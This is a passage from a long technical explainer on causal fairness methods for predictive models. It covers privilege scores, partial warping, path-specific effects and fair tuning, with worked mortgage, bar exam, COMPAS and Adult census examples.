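In Louisiana, the measured features account for about a quarter of the average disadvantage. In the other two places they account for none of it on balance, because loan purpose slightly favours non-white applicants. A path can matter to individuals even when its average contribution is small. In Louisiana, loan purpose contributes only −0.024 on average, but its contribution ranges from −0.247 to 0.183 across the middle 90% of non-white applicants. Its mean absolute contribution, 0.060, is the largest among the three features.

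The average privilege scores add little to the raw data. In Louisiana, lenders made loans to 70.7% of white applicants and 46.7% of non-white applicants, a gap of 24.0 points. The gaps in Wisconsin and New York County were 10.3 and 3.7 points. Each gap is within a point of the average score for that place. This is expected, because the graph has only sex and age as confounders and assumes that neither is associated with race, so it attributes the whole gap to causal paths. If part of the gap were spurious, for example because white and non-white applicants lived in areas with different housing markets, the score would still include it.

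Some of the individual scores seem implausible. The six lowest in Louisiana belong to non-white women with identical records, who each applied for $85,000 to buy a home. The real-world model gives them an 18% chance of getting the loan and the warped-world model gives them 100%, although only 71% of white applicants succeeded. Residual warping had changed their loan purpose from 1 to 0.24. White applicants keep their original values of 0 or 1, so a fraction identifies someone as non-white, and the warped-world model may have learned to treat such people separately. In New York County, the same method changed one applicant's loan amount from $15,000 to minus $84,770.

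fairadapt, which keeps yes-or-no features as yes or no, gives Louisiana's non-white applicants almost the same average score, −0.243. But the middle 90% of its scores run from −0.451 to −0.058, compared with −0.815 to 0.037 for residual warping. The group average therefore seems to depend little on the method, while the score of a particular applicant can depend on it heavily.

### What could explain the Louisiana remainder

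Bothmann and colleagues conclude that racial discrimination in mortgages works mainly through features missing from the data. They also say a direct effect is possible, and their results cannot distinguish the two. The graph omits credit score, income and savings, all of which influence lenders and may depend on race.

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential federal data that included many of these details. In 2018 and 2019, lenders rejected about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. Black applicants' credit scores were on average more than 40 points lower. After the economists accounted for credit scores, debts, the size of the loan relative to the property's value and other risks, the gap in rejection rates with white applicants was 2 percentage points for Black applicants and about 1 point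 for Hispanic and Asian applicants. They contrast these gaps with the 7 to 10 points found in earlier research that lacked credit scores and other key details.

Even the last 2 points may partly reflect missing information. Lenders' automated underwriting systems do not have access to race, but they still recommended minority applicants less often than white applicants with the same recorded risks. The systems must therefore have used information the economists did not have, such as cash reserves. Bhutta and colleagues then compared lenders by how readily they rejected white applicants with given recorded risks. The most lenient lenders had almost no unexplained racial gap, and stricter ones had larger gaps. That pattern makes sense if minority applicants are weaker on the unrecorded risks and strict lenders give those risks more weight.

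*Decomposing Discrimination* also attributes most of a racial gap to finances. Among 89,465 applications from New York State in 2022, the gap in denials was 7.9 points. Rajamanickam estimates that 77% of it ran through financial mediators and 23%, or about 1.8 points, was direct. The causal model uses debts, loan-to-value ratio, income and credit score as mediators, a fuller set than in the privilege score analysis.

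If hidden factors such as inherited wealth affect both an applicant's finances and the lender's decision, the direct part could be larger or smaller than 23%. Rajamanickam calls the 23% a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination that holds even with such factors, but the proof does not establish this. It assumes that the average outcome of people who have certain finances is the outcome that others would have if they were given those finances, and such hidden factors make that assumption invalid.

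None of this lowers Louisiana's average score of −0.249. Bhutta and colleagues count only unequal treatment by lenders, and they note that differences in credit risk may come from discrimination in jobs or education. A privilege score is designed to include those earlier harms, so Louisiana's average could remain at −0.249 even if every lender in the state ignored race.

The right policy depends on the source of the remainder. If lenders treat equally qualified applicants differently, the government should enforce fair lending law more strictly. If most of the gap comes from credit histories and savings, stricter enforcement will do little, and Bhutta and colleagues suggest financial education and better credit records instead. The Louisiana figures support further investigation, ideally with credit scores added to the graph, but they give no reason to prefer one of these policies.

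### Law students and the bar exam

The results for law students depend much less on the remainder. The data, from a national study published in 1998, cover 22,407 American students, of whom 1,343 were Black. The outcome is whether a student passed the bar exam; 77.8% of Black students and 95.9% of the others passed. The mediators are undergraduate grades and scores on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT).

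| Average for Black students | Residual warping | fairadapt |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege score | −0.149 | −0.159 |
| Undergraduate grades | −0.022 | −0.022 |
| LSAT score | −0.111 | −0.115 |
| Remainder | −0.015 | −0.023 |

About three-quarters of the disadvantage runs through the LSAT, whichever method the analyst uses. One Black student had a grade average of 2.0 and an LSAT score of 21. Residual warping raised these to 2.2 and 29, and the student's predicted chance of passing rose from 32% to 90%.

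Bothmann and colleagues infer that policies for racial equality should aim to equalise LSAT scores. More generally, they propose interpreting a path's average contribution as how much a policy could narrow the gap in predictions by removing the attribute's influence on that path. This is a reasonable way to choose which paths to investigate, but changing a prediction does not always change the outcome. If LSAT scores predict bar results because both reflect the quality of a student's earlier schooling, better schools could raise both. A coaching course that taught only test technique might raise LSAT scores by 8 points without changing the pass rate. The real-world model would predict the same improvement in either case.

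The sample also includes only people whom law schools had admitted. If schools accepted some students with low LSAT scores because of strengths the data do not record, the relation between LSAT scores and bar exam results could be different among applicants in general, including people like Bell who are still trying to get in.

### Training models to reduce privilege scores

The FAccT version of *Privilege Scores* includes an analysis that tests whether patterns in the scores are statistically significant, and a training method called multi-PS. *Privilege Scores for Fairness-Aware ML* (Bothmann, Dandl and colleagues, 2025) describes its forerunner, Multi-PrivScore, as an in-processing method, which makes a model fairer during training. Warping instead corrects the data before training.

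Multi-PS uses multi-objective optimisation to search for models that do well on several goals at once, including keeping privilege scores small. When the goals conflict, there is usually no single best model, so the search produces a range of models, each of which could improve on one goal only by doing worse on another.

In the credit score example, the woman with an income of 0.8 has a real-world prediction of 3.4 and a warped-world prediction of 8.4, so a model would have to predict 8.4 to bring her privilege score to zero. Women like her have an average score of 3.4 in the real world, so its predictions for them would be 5 points too high on average. A man of the same age and income has a prediction of 5.4 in both worlds. To give both of them a privilege score of zero, the model would have to predict 8.4 for her and 5.4 for him, which it can do only if its inputs include gender or information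 that reveals it.

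## Partially warped features: undoing one of several influences on a feature

In the loan example, gender affects a woman's income both through her career and through what employers pay her within it. To measure how much each influence lowers her income, an analyst has to estimate what she would earn if only that influence were removed. An income corrected for one influence but not the other is partially warped.

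Bothmann and colleagues describe the idea in an appendix to the 2025 preprint of *Privilege Scores*. Three arrows in their graph matter for income:

- A → M1, from gender to career (the career arrow)
- A → M2, from gender to income (the income arrow)
- M1 → M2, from career to income

Warping removes only arrows that leave gender, so the third one always stays. People in better-paid careers earn more in the warped world too.

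A feature can be partially warped only if at least two arrows leaving the protected attribute reach it, directly or through other features. A dataset can therefore mix warped and real values without containing a partially warped feature. In the earlier example of a woman's loan size and savings, neither feature affected the other, so removing only the arrow to savings produced a record with a fully warped savings value and her real loan size. Each of those features has two versions, but income in this graph has four. If gender also affected education, and education affected career, income would have eight.

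"Partially" means that only some of the influences on a feature are undone, not that its value moves part of the way to the fully warped value. If a woman earns 30 and her fully warped income is 41, the midpoint of 35.5 does not correspond to removing any particular arrow in the causal graph.

### Keeping the rank and changing the comparison

The preprint has symbols for partially warped incomes but no formula for calculating them. One can be derived from the rank definition in *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*, where Bothmann and colleagues find a person's rank using the real values of a variable's causes and then look up the new value using the warped ones. For income, the first step is to find the woman's rank among women of her age with her real career:

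p = P(M2 ≤ m2 | M1=m1, C=c, A=0)

Full warping then gives her the income at rank p among men of her age who have her warped career, m1′. This step makes two changes at once. It switches from women's incomes to men's, which removes the income arrow, and from her real career to her warped one, which removes the career arrow. Partial warping makes only one of the changes. Let Q(p; group, career) be the income at rank p among people of her age in that group and career. The four versions are:

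- no arrow removed: Q(p; women, m1)
- income arrow removed: Q(p; men, m1)
- career arrow removed: Q(p; women, m1′)
- both removed: Q(p; men, m1′)

The first is her real income and the last is her fully warped income. The other two are partially warped.

Her rank p is the same in all four and always comes from her real group and real career. If the analyst ranked her again among women with her warped career and then looked up the income at that new rank, the two steps would cancel out and return her real income.

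Residual warping is enough to compute the formula. Career is now an input to both income models, so in the notation of the five steps, the four incomes are f0(c, m1) + r, f1(c, m1) + r′, f0(c, m1′) + r and f1(c, m1′) + r′.

### One woman's income

Suppose that M1 is a career level, M2 is income in thousands, and A is 0 for women and 1 for men. Age plays no part, and average income is

M2 = 20 + 5·M1 + 2·A·M1

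Each career level is worth 5 to a woman and 7 to a man. The bank's model, trained on real data, predicts the probability of repayment as

0.1 + 0.05·M1 + 0.01·M2

A woman at level 2 earns the average for women at that level. Warping raises her career level to 3.

| Arrows removed | Income model | Career level | Income | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Women's | 2 | 30 | 0.50 |
| Income arrow | Men's | 2 | 34 | 0.54 |
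| Career arrow | Women's | 3 | 35 | 0.60 |
| Both | Men's | 3 | 41 | 0.66 |

If she earned 33 instead, she would be 3 above the women's average. Suppose a man of equal rank is 5 above the men's average. Her four incomes would then be 33, 39, 38 and 46. The extra 2 appears only in the incomes calculated with the men's model, so any difference in how widely men's and women's incomes vary counts towards the income arrow.

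The two arrows interact, because a rise of one career level is worth more on the men's pay scale. To get privilege score contributions, the analyst averages over the two orders of removal:

| Order of removal | Career arrow | Income arrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career arrow first | −0.10 | −0.06 | −0.16 |
| Income arrow first | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Average | −0.11 | −0.05 | −0.16 |

About two-thirds of the disadvantage that reaches her through these two features comes from gender's influence on her career.

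### Crediting arrows or crediting features

An analyst without partially warped incomes might instead swap in the fully warped values one at a time. Changing only her career level to 3 gives a prediction of 0.55, and changing only her income to 41 gives 0.61. The contributions are then −0.05 for career and −0.11 for income, the reverse of the previous result.

The two methods differ by 0.06 of the total. Full warping raises her income by 11. On average, 6 of this comes from her higher career level and 5 from the men's pay scale. Swapping features attributes all 11 to income, because income is the entry that changes in the bank's records. Removing arrows attributes the 6 to career, because gender caused that part of the loss by leading to a lower-paid career.

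The difference is clearest if employers pay women and men equally for the same job. Average income is then 20 + 5·M1 for everyone, her warped income is 35, and her disadvantage is 0.10. Removing arrows assigns all of this disadvantage to career and none to the income arrow, which has no influence. Swapping features assigns 0.05 to career and 0.05 to income. A government that relied on swapping features might pass an equal-pay law to remove half the disadvantage, but the law would have no effect because pay for the same job is already equal.

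Swapping features can still help answer questions about the bank's model. It shows that most of this woman's disadvantage enters the prediction through the income field, whatever caused it.

Medical statisticians face a similar choice. *Causal machine learning for high-dimensional mediation analysis using interventional effects* (2025) distinguishes between shifting one mediator along with its "flow-on effects" on other mediators and shifting it alone. It proposes shifting the mediator alone when researchers are unsure which mediators affect which. Removing the career arrow includes the flow-on effect on income, which swapping the career value leaves out. Calculating partially warped incomes therefore requires knowing whether career affects income.

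### A separate input for each arrow

An ordinary intervention sets gender to the same value in every equation. An edge intervention sets it separately for each arrow (edge is another word for arrow). In the structural causal model, this means replacing A with a1 in the career equation and with a2 in the income equation:

M1 = f_1(a1, C, U_1)

M2 = f_2(a2, C, M1, U_2)

For a woman, setting both to 0 gives her real income, and setting both to 1 gives the income she would have under an ordinary intervention. The two mixed settings give the partially warped incomes. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017), a paper on tailoring medical treatment to individuals, presents edge interventions as a generalisation of ordinary ones. The nested counterfactual used to decompose an outcome gap is also an edge intervention, since it sets gender to male for the outcome and to female for the mediators.

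Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, give a general formula for calculating the results of edge interventions from data. In this graph, the average prediction for women is

Σ R(c, m1, m2) × P(m1 | A=a1, c) × P(m2 | A=a2, m1, c) × P(c | A=0)

where R is the bank's real-world model and Σ adds up over all ages, careers and incomes. To remove only the career arrow, the analyst takes careers from men of the same age (a1 = 1) and, for each career, incomes from the women who have it (a2 = 0). Every term is an ordinary proportion in the data.

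This works only if career and income have no hidden common cause. Suppose ambitious women both reach higher career levels and negotiate higher pay. Women at level 3 then earn more than women at level 2 partly because they are more ambitious, so the estimated step from 30 to 35 overstates how much a higher career level would raise this woman's pay. If women also need more ambition than men to reach level 2, the women and men at that level differ in ambition, and the estimate of 34 from comparing them is wrong too.

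As with full warping, the average does not depend on the rank assumption, but the figures of 34, 35 and 41 for one particular woman do.

Some experiments come close to setting gender differently for different arrows. A researcher could send employers identical applications under randomly chosen male and female names. This changes the gender signal that may affect pay offers without changing anyone's career. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops this idea by splitting a cause into separate components that act through different arrows. Its framework needs no nested counterfactuals, and future randomised trials could test its claims.

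### When one variable needs two values

Removing an arrow removes every path that contains it. Gender affects the outcome through career along two paths, A → M1 → Y and A → M1 → M2 → Y, the second of which also passes through income. To remove only the second path, the analyst cannot remove A → M1, because both paths share it. Instead, for a woman, the income equation must use the career she would have had as a man, while the outcome equation uses her actual career.

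Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable in this position a recanting witness, because it passes on one value of the cause along one path and a different value along another. A variable is a recanting witness if an open path leads to it from the cause and both an open and a blocked path lead from it to the outcome. They prove that when a graph contains such a variable, the effect generally can't be determined even from every possible experiment on the variables in the graph. Experiments are enough when there is no recanting witness and no variables share a hidden cause.

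Their main example is the AIDS drug AZT. In their model, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics only as often as they would without AZT. This is impossible to determine because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the use of antibiotics. For the direct effect, pneumonia must occur as it does with AZT, but for the use of antibiotics, it must occur as it does without AZT. The same question about painkillers can be answered because headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so it is enough to block the arrow from AZT to headaches.

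A small loan example, adapted from their proof, shows what information is missing. Careers are either secure or insecure, and there are three equally common types of people. Two models describe the careers they would have as women and as men:

| Type | First model, as a woman | First model, as a man | Second model, as a woman | Second model, as a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Secure | Insecure | Secure | Secure |
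| 2 | Insecure | Secure | Insecure | Secure |
| 3 | Insecure | Secure | Insecure | Insecure |

In both models, a third of women and two-thirds of men have secure careers, so even an experiment that assigned gender at random could not distinguish between the models.

Suppose a secure career always brings a high income and an insecure one a low income, and gender affects income and repayment only through career. Borrowers with a secure career or a high income always repay, and the rest have a 50% chance of repaying. Under these assumptions, 67% of women repay in reality. Removing the career arrow gives women the careers they would have had as men, which raises the figure to 83% in both models.

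If we remove only the path through income, each woman keeps her real career but receives the income that would have followed from her career as a man. In the first model, every woman then has either a secure career or a high income, so 100% repay. In the second, women of the third type have neither, so 83% of women repay. We cannot determine which answer is right from data on careers, incomes and repayment.

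The assumption that people keep their rank rules out the first model, in which the women with the best careers would have had the worst careers as men. An analyst who makes this assumption therefore has to choose the second model, and warping can then produce a number for a single path. For the woman at career level 2, the record would combine her real career with an income of 35, and the prediction would be 0.55. However, even the average for all women now depends on the rank assumption, which no experiment can test. The average does not depend on it when whole arrows are removed.

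Avin and colleagues note that linear models are an exception to this problem. The bank's formula in the income example adds a career term and an income term, so the average prediction depends only on average career and average income, not on which woman has which combination. The repayment formula in the three-type example does not have this property, and neither do many machine learning models, including the random forest that Bothmann and colleagues used to test privilege scores.

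Avin and colleagues also prove that every path effect that can be determined in this way is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows leaving the cause. This supports defining privilege score contributions by arrow. A contribution for each complete path would be more detailed, but in many graphs the data would not be enough to determine it.

The limit affects questions that sound ordinary. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) considers a graph of the same shape and separates all the influence that passes through the second mediator from the rest. In the loan example, this means asking how much of gender's effect runs through income. The answer has to include A → M1 → M2 → Y and leave out A → M1 → Y, which makes career a recanting witness. Swapping in a fully warped income has the same problem, because a record with career level 2 and an income of 41 combines her real career, used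 to predict repayment, with an income based on her warped career.

Statisticians can avoid the conflict by changing the question. When *Causal machine learning for high-dimensional mediation analysis using interventional effects* shifts one mediator alone, it draws that mediator from one distribution and the others from another, both for people with the same confounders:

P(other mediators as in one group) × P(the shifted mediator as in the other group)

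Each woman would receive an income drawn at random from those of men her age, without regard to her own career. The calculation then doesn't require knowing what career she would have had as a man. We can use it to estimate a policy's average effect, but not how much of an individual applicant's disadvantage came through income.

*Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) instead looks for a predictor that does not respond to the protected attribute along a forbidden path but still responds along an allowed one. One of its results is that such a predictor exists if the forbidden path contains a variable, other than the protected attribute, that either is not on the allowed path or shows no interaction between its parents on the two paths. In the loan graph, income meets this condition because it is not on the path that runs directly from career to the outcome. A bank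 could therefore build such a predictor even though it cannot determine how removing the forbidden path would have affected repayment.

### Software and experiments

Bothmann and colleagues state in the 2025 preprint that existing warping methods needed modification before they could fully carry out partial warping. They restricted their experiments to graphs that do not need partial warping, and they describe the gap as a task for developers of warping methods rather than a flaw in privilege score contributions. The abstract of their 2026 FAccT version does not mention partial warping.

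Existing software already provides much of what these calculations need. Exempting career from correction in fairadapt should produce the income of 34, because the program would then compare the woman with men who have her real career. The income of 35 requires using a career value taken from men in the women's income model, which is less usual. With residual warping, an analyst could calculate it from models that the program has already fitted.

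However, the calculation may be unreliable if hardly any women reach career level 3, because the women's model then has to extrapolate to estimate what women would earn there. This problem is worst where gender affects careers most strongly, which is also where separating the two arrows matters most. Full warping uses the men's model at level 3, where more data is available.

Yes-or-no features cause another difficulty, because residual warping can change a career coded 0 or 1 to 0.6. If women earn 28 on average in the first career and 40 in the second, a linear model assigns an income of 35.2 to a career that does not exist. That may be acceptable as an average over possible careers, but it is a strange income for one applicant. With fairadapt, which assigns such features partly at random, an applicant's partially warped income would depend on the random draw.

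Avoiding partial warping also has a drawback, because the analyst must assume that no mediator affects another. The mediators in the mortgage experiments probably affect one another. A loan to buy a home is usually larger than one to improve it, and a larger loan raises the borrower's debt ratio. If the graph included arrows for these effects, race would affect the loan amount both directly and through loan purpose, and would affect the debt ratio through loan purpose and loan amount.

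In Louisiana, loan amount accounted for slightly more of non-white applicants' average disadvantage than loan purpose did. If loan purpose does affect loan amount, these contributions come closer to crediting features than arrows. Some of loan amount's share could then belong to loan purpose, and their order could change, as it did for career and income.

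## Correcting only the paths judged unfair

Full warping removes every effect of gender from a woman's record. Partial warping undoes one influence at a time, but Bothmann and colleagues use it only to measure how much each influence contributes. Other researchers decide which of gender's influences are unfair and correct the final decision for only those.

### Resolving variables and proxies

The University of California, Berkeley, once admitted a smaller share of female applicants than male applicants because women applied to more competitive departments. Within departments, women did slightly better. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) uses this case to introduce resolving variables, which the protected attribute influences in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. If department choice is a resolving variable, the path from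 sex through department choice to admission (A → M → Y) is acceptable, and only the direct arrow A → Y is a problem.

A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if some causal path from the protected attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. Kilbertus and colleagues call this the skeptic viewpoint, since every path is suspect until a resolving variable justifies it. The benevolent viewpoint accepts every path except those that run through a proxy. A proxy is a variable, such as an applicant's name, that the protected attribute influences and that should not affect the prediction. A prediction Ŷ is free of proxy discrimination if, for any two values p and p′,

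P(Ŷ | proxy set to p) = P(Ŷ | proxy set to p′)

Nothing in a causal graph distinguishes a resolving variable from a proxy. Someone who thinks women choose their departments freely would call department choice resolving, but a critic could call it a proxy if the university favoured certain departments because few women applied to them. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, even when everyone agrees on the labels, no criterion based only on observed data can show in general whether a prediction has unresolved discrimination.

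They also show why a bank may need to know an applicant's gender to correct for it. Suppose career (M1) is resolving, income (M2) is not, and

M2 = A + 0.5M1

plus noise. The bank's score is

Ŷ = λ1M1 + λ2M2

Among people with the same career, gender still changes the score by λ2. If the bank cannot use gender, it has to set λ2 to zero and ignore income completely, which also discards the acceptable effect of career on income. If it can use gender, it can subtract the unwanted part:

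Ŷ = λ1M1 + λ2(M2 − A)

This lowers each man's income by 1, to what a woman in his career with the same noise term would earn. The result is a partially warped income with women as the reference group. It keeps the influence of career and removes the effect of gender on pay within a career.

A similar subtraction removes proxy discrimination. If a proxy raises a test score by β per unit, the prediction can use the test score minus β times the proxy. An ordinary regression of the test score on the proxy gives the wrong β if the protected attribute affects both.

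### What happens downstream of a resolving variable

The fairadapt program lets an analyst exempt certain features, called resolving variables, from correction. It still adapts the other features that the protected attribute affects, including those that depend on a resolving variable.

The woman from the partial warping example shows the consequences.

| Resolving variable | Career level | Income | Predicted repayment |
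|---|---|---|---|
| No correction at all | 2 | 30 | 0.50 |
| Career | 2 | 34 | 0.54 |
| Income | 3 | 30 | 0.55 |
| None | 3 | 41 | 0.66 |

If career is resolving, she gets the partially warped income of 34, which reflects gender's influence on her career but not on her pay within it. If income is resolving, her income stays at 30 and reflects both influences. Exempting a feature therefore means accepting every influence on it, including any discrimination earlier in the person's life. No choice of resolving variables produces the fourth possible income, 35, which corrects her career but keeps the women's pay scale.

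Plečko and Meinshausen point out that a resolving variable with no causal effect on the outcome can still create a gap in predictions. Suppose career affects neither income nor repayment, but a bank treats it as resolving and trains its model on adapted incomes and real repayments. The real repayments still reflect gender's effect on income but the adapted incomes don't, so the model can use career as a stand-in for gender. Plečko and Meinshausen therefore also require that the gap be no larger than the causal effect of the resolving variables can explain. In this example, training on adapted repayments would solve the problem.

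### Limiting an effect during training

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, change the model instead of the data. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose the unfair paths and write their combined effect as a formula that can be estimated from data.
2. Choose how large an effect to tolerate.
3. Among the models that keep the estimated effect within this range, find the one that makes the observed data most probable.
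4. Use this model to predict outcomes for new people, averaging over the features whose equations it restricts.

In the credit score example, gender adds 2 points directly and 3 through income. If both paths are unfair, the constraint requires the total of 5 to become zero. A model can satisfy it by giving gender a coefficient of −3, which offsets the effect through income.

The fourth step is necessary because a new applicant's income comes from the real world, where gender has already affected it. Nabi and Shpitser average over the incomes that people of her gender and age would have in the "fair world" their model describes, rather than estimating what she herself would earn there. Two women of the same age then get the same prediction, even if one earns far more than the other. They accept this loss of information because using all the information as effectively as possible produces the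 discrimination.

They tested the method on the Adult census data, where the outcome is high income. They treated the direct effect of gender and all paths through marital status as unfair. Without a constraint, a woman's odds of a high income would be 3.16 times as high if her gender were male and her marital status were what it would have been for a man. Limiting this ratio to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%.

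One analysis of the COMPAS data treated only the direct effect of race as unfair and allowed race to affect predictions through prior convictions. The constrained model was 66.4% accurate, compared with 67.8% for the unconstrained model and 64.0% for a model that left out race.

The "fair world" resembles the FiND world, and the formula in the first step is of the same kind as the one for the average result of partial warping. But Nabi and Shpitser restrict an average and do not compute a corrected income for anyone. An average effect of zero can also occur when opposite effects on different people cancel out, as in the earlier startup example.

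### Recalculating one person's features

*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) corrects the individual's record when the model makes its prediction. It defines a decision as fair if it would have been the same had the person's protected attribute been different along the unfair paths only. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that this kind of definition becomes ordinary counterfactual fairness if every path is unfair.

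Suppose a bank considers gender's effect on career unfair but accepts its effect on pay within a career. For the woman at level 2, the steps are:

1. Fit a model for each variable using its parents in the causal graph.
2. Compare her record with the models to estimate her noise terms.
3. Recalculate her career with gender set to male. This raises it to level 3.
4. Recalculate her income from the new career and her own noise term, but leave gender as female in the income equation. Women at level 3 earn 35 on average, and her noise term is zero, so her new income is 35.
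5. Predict repayment from the new values. If the direct effect of gender is unfair too, set gender to male in the repayment equation.

Her predicted chance of repayment is 0.60. Partial warping gives the same new income when it removes only the career arrow, but fairadapt cannot produce it by exempting a feature. This method is the closest one here to partial warping. But Chiappa and Gillam use the corrected record to make the decision, while privilege scores compare several such records to divide up a disadvantage. Chiappa and Gillam also fit the repayment model to real outcomes, whereas Bothmann and colleagues train the warped-world model on warped outcomes.

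Another difference is that Chiappa and Gillam preserve a person's noise terms, whereas warping preserves her rank. If the fitted model is wrong, the noise terms can contain information about gender. For example, a straight line fitted to a curved relation might leave mostly positive noise for women and mostly negative noise for men. Chiappa and Gillam therefore use a neural network to estimate a hidden variable for each corrected feature, and penalise the network if the variable's distribution differs between women and men. Warping has less need for such a penalty because women's ranks among women and men's ranks among men have the same distribution by construction.

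Chiappa and Gillam used the Adult data with the same unfair paths as Nabi and Shpitser, and turned on the penalty after 5,000 training steps.

| Training steps | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 82.9% | 81.7% |
| 8,000 | 82.9% | 80.2% |
| 15,000 | 82.7% | 79.4% |
| 20,000 | 80.6% | 74.0% |

At 5,000 steps, the hidden variable for marital status still differed greatly between women and men, so the 81.7% came from an incomplete correction. By 20,000 steps, the corrected model was no better than a dummy classifier, which ignores people's features. The 72% that Nabi and Shpitser reported is even lower. The results at 8,000 and 15,000 steps suggest that keeping individual information helps a lot, but when to stop training is a matter of judgement.

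They also altered the Berkeley admissions data to add direct discrimination against women. A model that used gender and department predicted 71.6% of the altered decisions correctly, and one that used only the effect of department predicted 67.9%. Their method reached 67.1%, so it removed the direct effect while losing little information about department.

These calculations become impractical when the input is an image with thousands of pixels. Tian, He and colleagues (2024), in *SPARC*, consider chest X-rays, where a patient's sex may affect the chance of a disease and the disease affects the image. They want to keep that path and block the direct influence of sex on the image. One network masks parts of the image while another is trained to predict the patient's sex from the masked image and the true diagnosis. If the second network predicts sex no better than it could from the diagnosis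 alone, the masked image adds no information about sex. Tian and colleagues prove that this is enough to remove the direct effect, so the method doesn't require estimating how a particular patient's X-ray would have looked had their sex been different.

### How much influence an allowed path should have

Blocking an unfair path can change how much influence passes through a fair one. In the credit score example,

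Y = 2A + 3M + C

suppose a bank accepts the effect of gender through income but not its direct effect. It deletes gender and fits the model again. If gender accounts for half of the variation in income among people of the same age, the coefficient on income rises from 3 to 4, because income now partly stands in for gender. One of the two forbidden points has returned through the allowed path.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, set a target for allowed paths that rules this out. They start from a business necessity set, which lists the routes that a court or society accepts, and apply one rule to the routes in it and another to the rest:

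- along a disallowed route, the effect of A on the prediction must be zero
- along an allowed route, the effect of A on the prediction must equal its effect on the real outcome

They call the first requirement causal statistical parity and the second causal predictive parity. In the credit score example, a bank that allows the indirect and spurious routes needs a prediction with a direct part of 0, an indirect part of 3 and a spurious part of 1. The formula 3M + C meets these targets, but the refitted model with a coefficient of 4 on income does not.

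The names come from two familiar requirements, predictive parity and statistical parity (also called demographic parity). A predictor cannot satisfy both unless the outcome is unrelated to the protected attribute. Plečko and Bareinboim argue that these are two ends of a spectrum. An empty business necessity set leads to statistical parity, and a set that contains every route leads to predictive parity. The two requirements still conflict, but choosing between them becomes a decision about which routes to allow.

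They apply the test to COMPAS and suppose that a court allows the spurious effect, which runs through age and gender, but not the direct or indirect effect of race. The table shows how many percentage points each effect adds to the gap between non-white and white defendants, with 95% margins.

| Route | Actual reoffending | COMPAS prediction | Prediction corrected with fairadapt |
|---|---|---|---|
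| Direct (disallowed) | −0.1 ± 2.6 | 6.0 ± 3.0 | −0.7 ± 1.1 |
| Indirect (disallowed) | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 7.7 ± 1.5 | 0.3 ± 2.0 |
| Spurious (allowed) | 3.2 ± 1.5 | 3.8 ± 1.6 | 2.8 ± 1.2 |

The corrected predictions pass because their direct and indirect effects are not clearly different from zero, and their spurious effect is close to the one in actual reoffending. COMPAS fails on both disallowed routes, the direct and the indirect. It might fail even if the court allowed the indirect route, because its indirect effect is 7.7 points, compared with 5.1 points in actual reoffending.

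Plečko and Bareinboim go too far in concluding that the direct effect of 6 points clearly violates the disparate treatment doctrine. According to Nabi and Shpitser, the COMPAS model does not use race but does use family history and social status, which are missing from the graph. Any influence of race through those inputs would appear as a direct effect.

### Matching slopes instead of averages

Comparing two groups is awkward when the protected attribute is continuous, such as age, because there are too many pairs of values. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* replaces these comparisons with slopes, which measure how fast a prediction changes with an input. The effect along a path is the product of the slopes of its arrows. This product must be zero on a forbidden path, while each slope on an allowed path must equal the corresponding slope in the real world.

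A predictor that satisfies both conditions does not always exist. In the version of the credit score example where gender and income interact, one extra unit of income adds 3 points for a woman and 4 for a man. A predictor has to use gender to match both slopes, but the ban on the direct effect prevents this. In general, if the direct effect is forbidden and the effect of income is allowed, a fair predictor exists only if gender and income do not interact. Plečko and Bareinboim's test is easier to pass because it compares average effects, and a single slope between 3 and 4 can match an average.

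The method, called fair tuning, first trains a neural network without any constraint. It then adjusts a copy of the network to minimise

distance from the first network's predictions + λ1 × size of forbidden slopes + λ2 × change in allowed slopes

If no perfectly fair predictor exists, the weights λ1 and λ2 determine the compromise.

The paper tests this on simulated data with a protected attribute X, an associated variable Z and a mediator W. Only the direct effect of X is forbidden. In one version, the outcome is

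Y = −X + Z + W

plus noise. When the authors penalised only the forbidden slope, it went from −1 to about 0, as intended. But the slopes of W and Z fell from about 1 to about 0.5 each, because the network used them to make up for the missing effect of X. When the authors also penalised changes in the allowed slopes, a heavier penalty reduced both kinds of error. In the second version, the outcome is the product X × Z × W, so the variables interact. There, a heavier penalty brought the forbidden slope closer to zero but did not improve the match on the allowed slopes.

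In the COMPAS data, the direct effects of race, sex and age are forbidden, but paths through prior offences and the degree of the charge are allowed. The table gives averages over 1,000 resampled datasets.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Error on forbidden paths | Error on allowed paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 69% | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Forbidden slopes only (λ1 = 10) | 64% | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Fair tuning (λ1 = 10, λ2 = 1) | 65% | 0.00 | 0.22 |
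| Fair tuning (λ1 = 10, λ2 = 10) | 66% | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Fair tuning with equal weights does slightly worse on the forbidden paths but matches the allowed ones much better. The unconstrained network has zero mismatch on the allowed paths by definition, because with real data it has to serve as the standard for the allowed slopes. If it has learned those slopes badly, fair tuning preserves the mistake.

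Slopes are also less reliable for variables with only two values, because a network's output can be flat at 0 and at 1 but change in between. With equal weights, the average slope for sex was 0.01, but changing a person's recorded sex moved the network's output by 0.11 on average. The paper recommends comparing the two groups directly in such cases.

### Is career choice a legitimate path?

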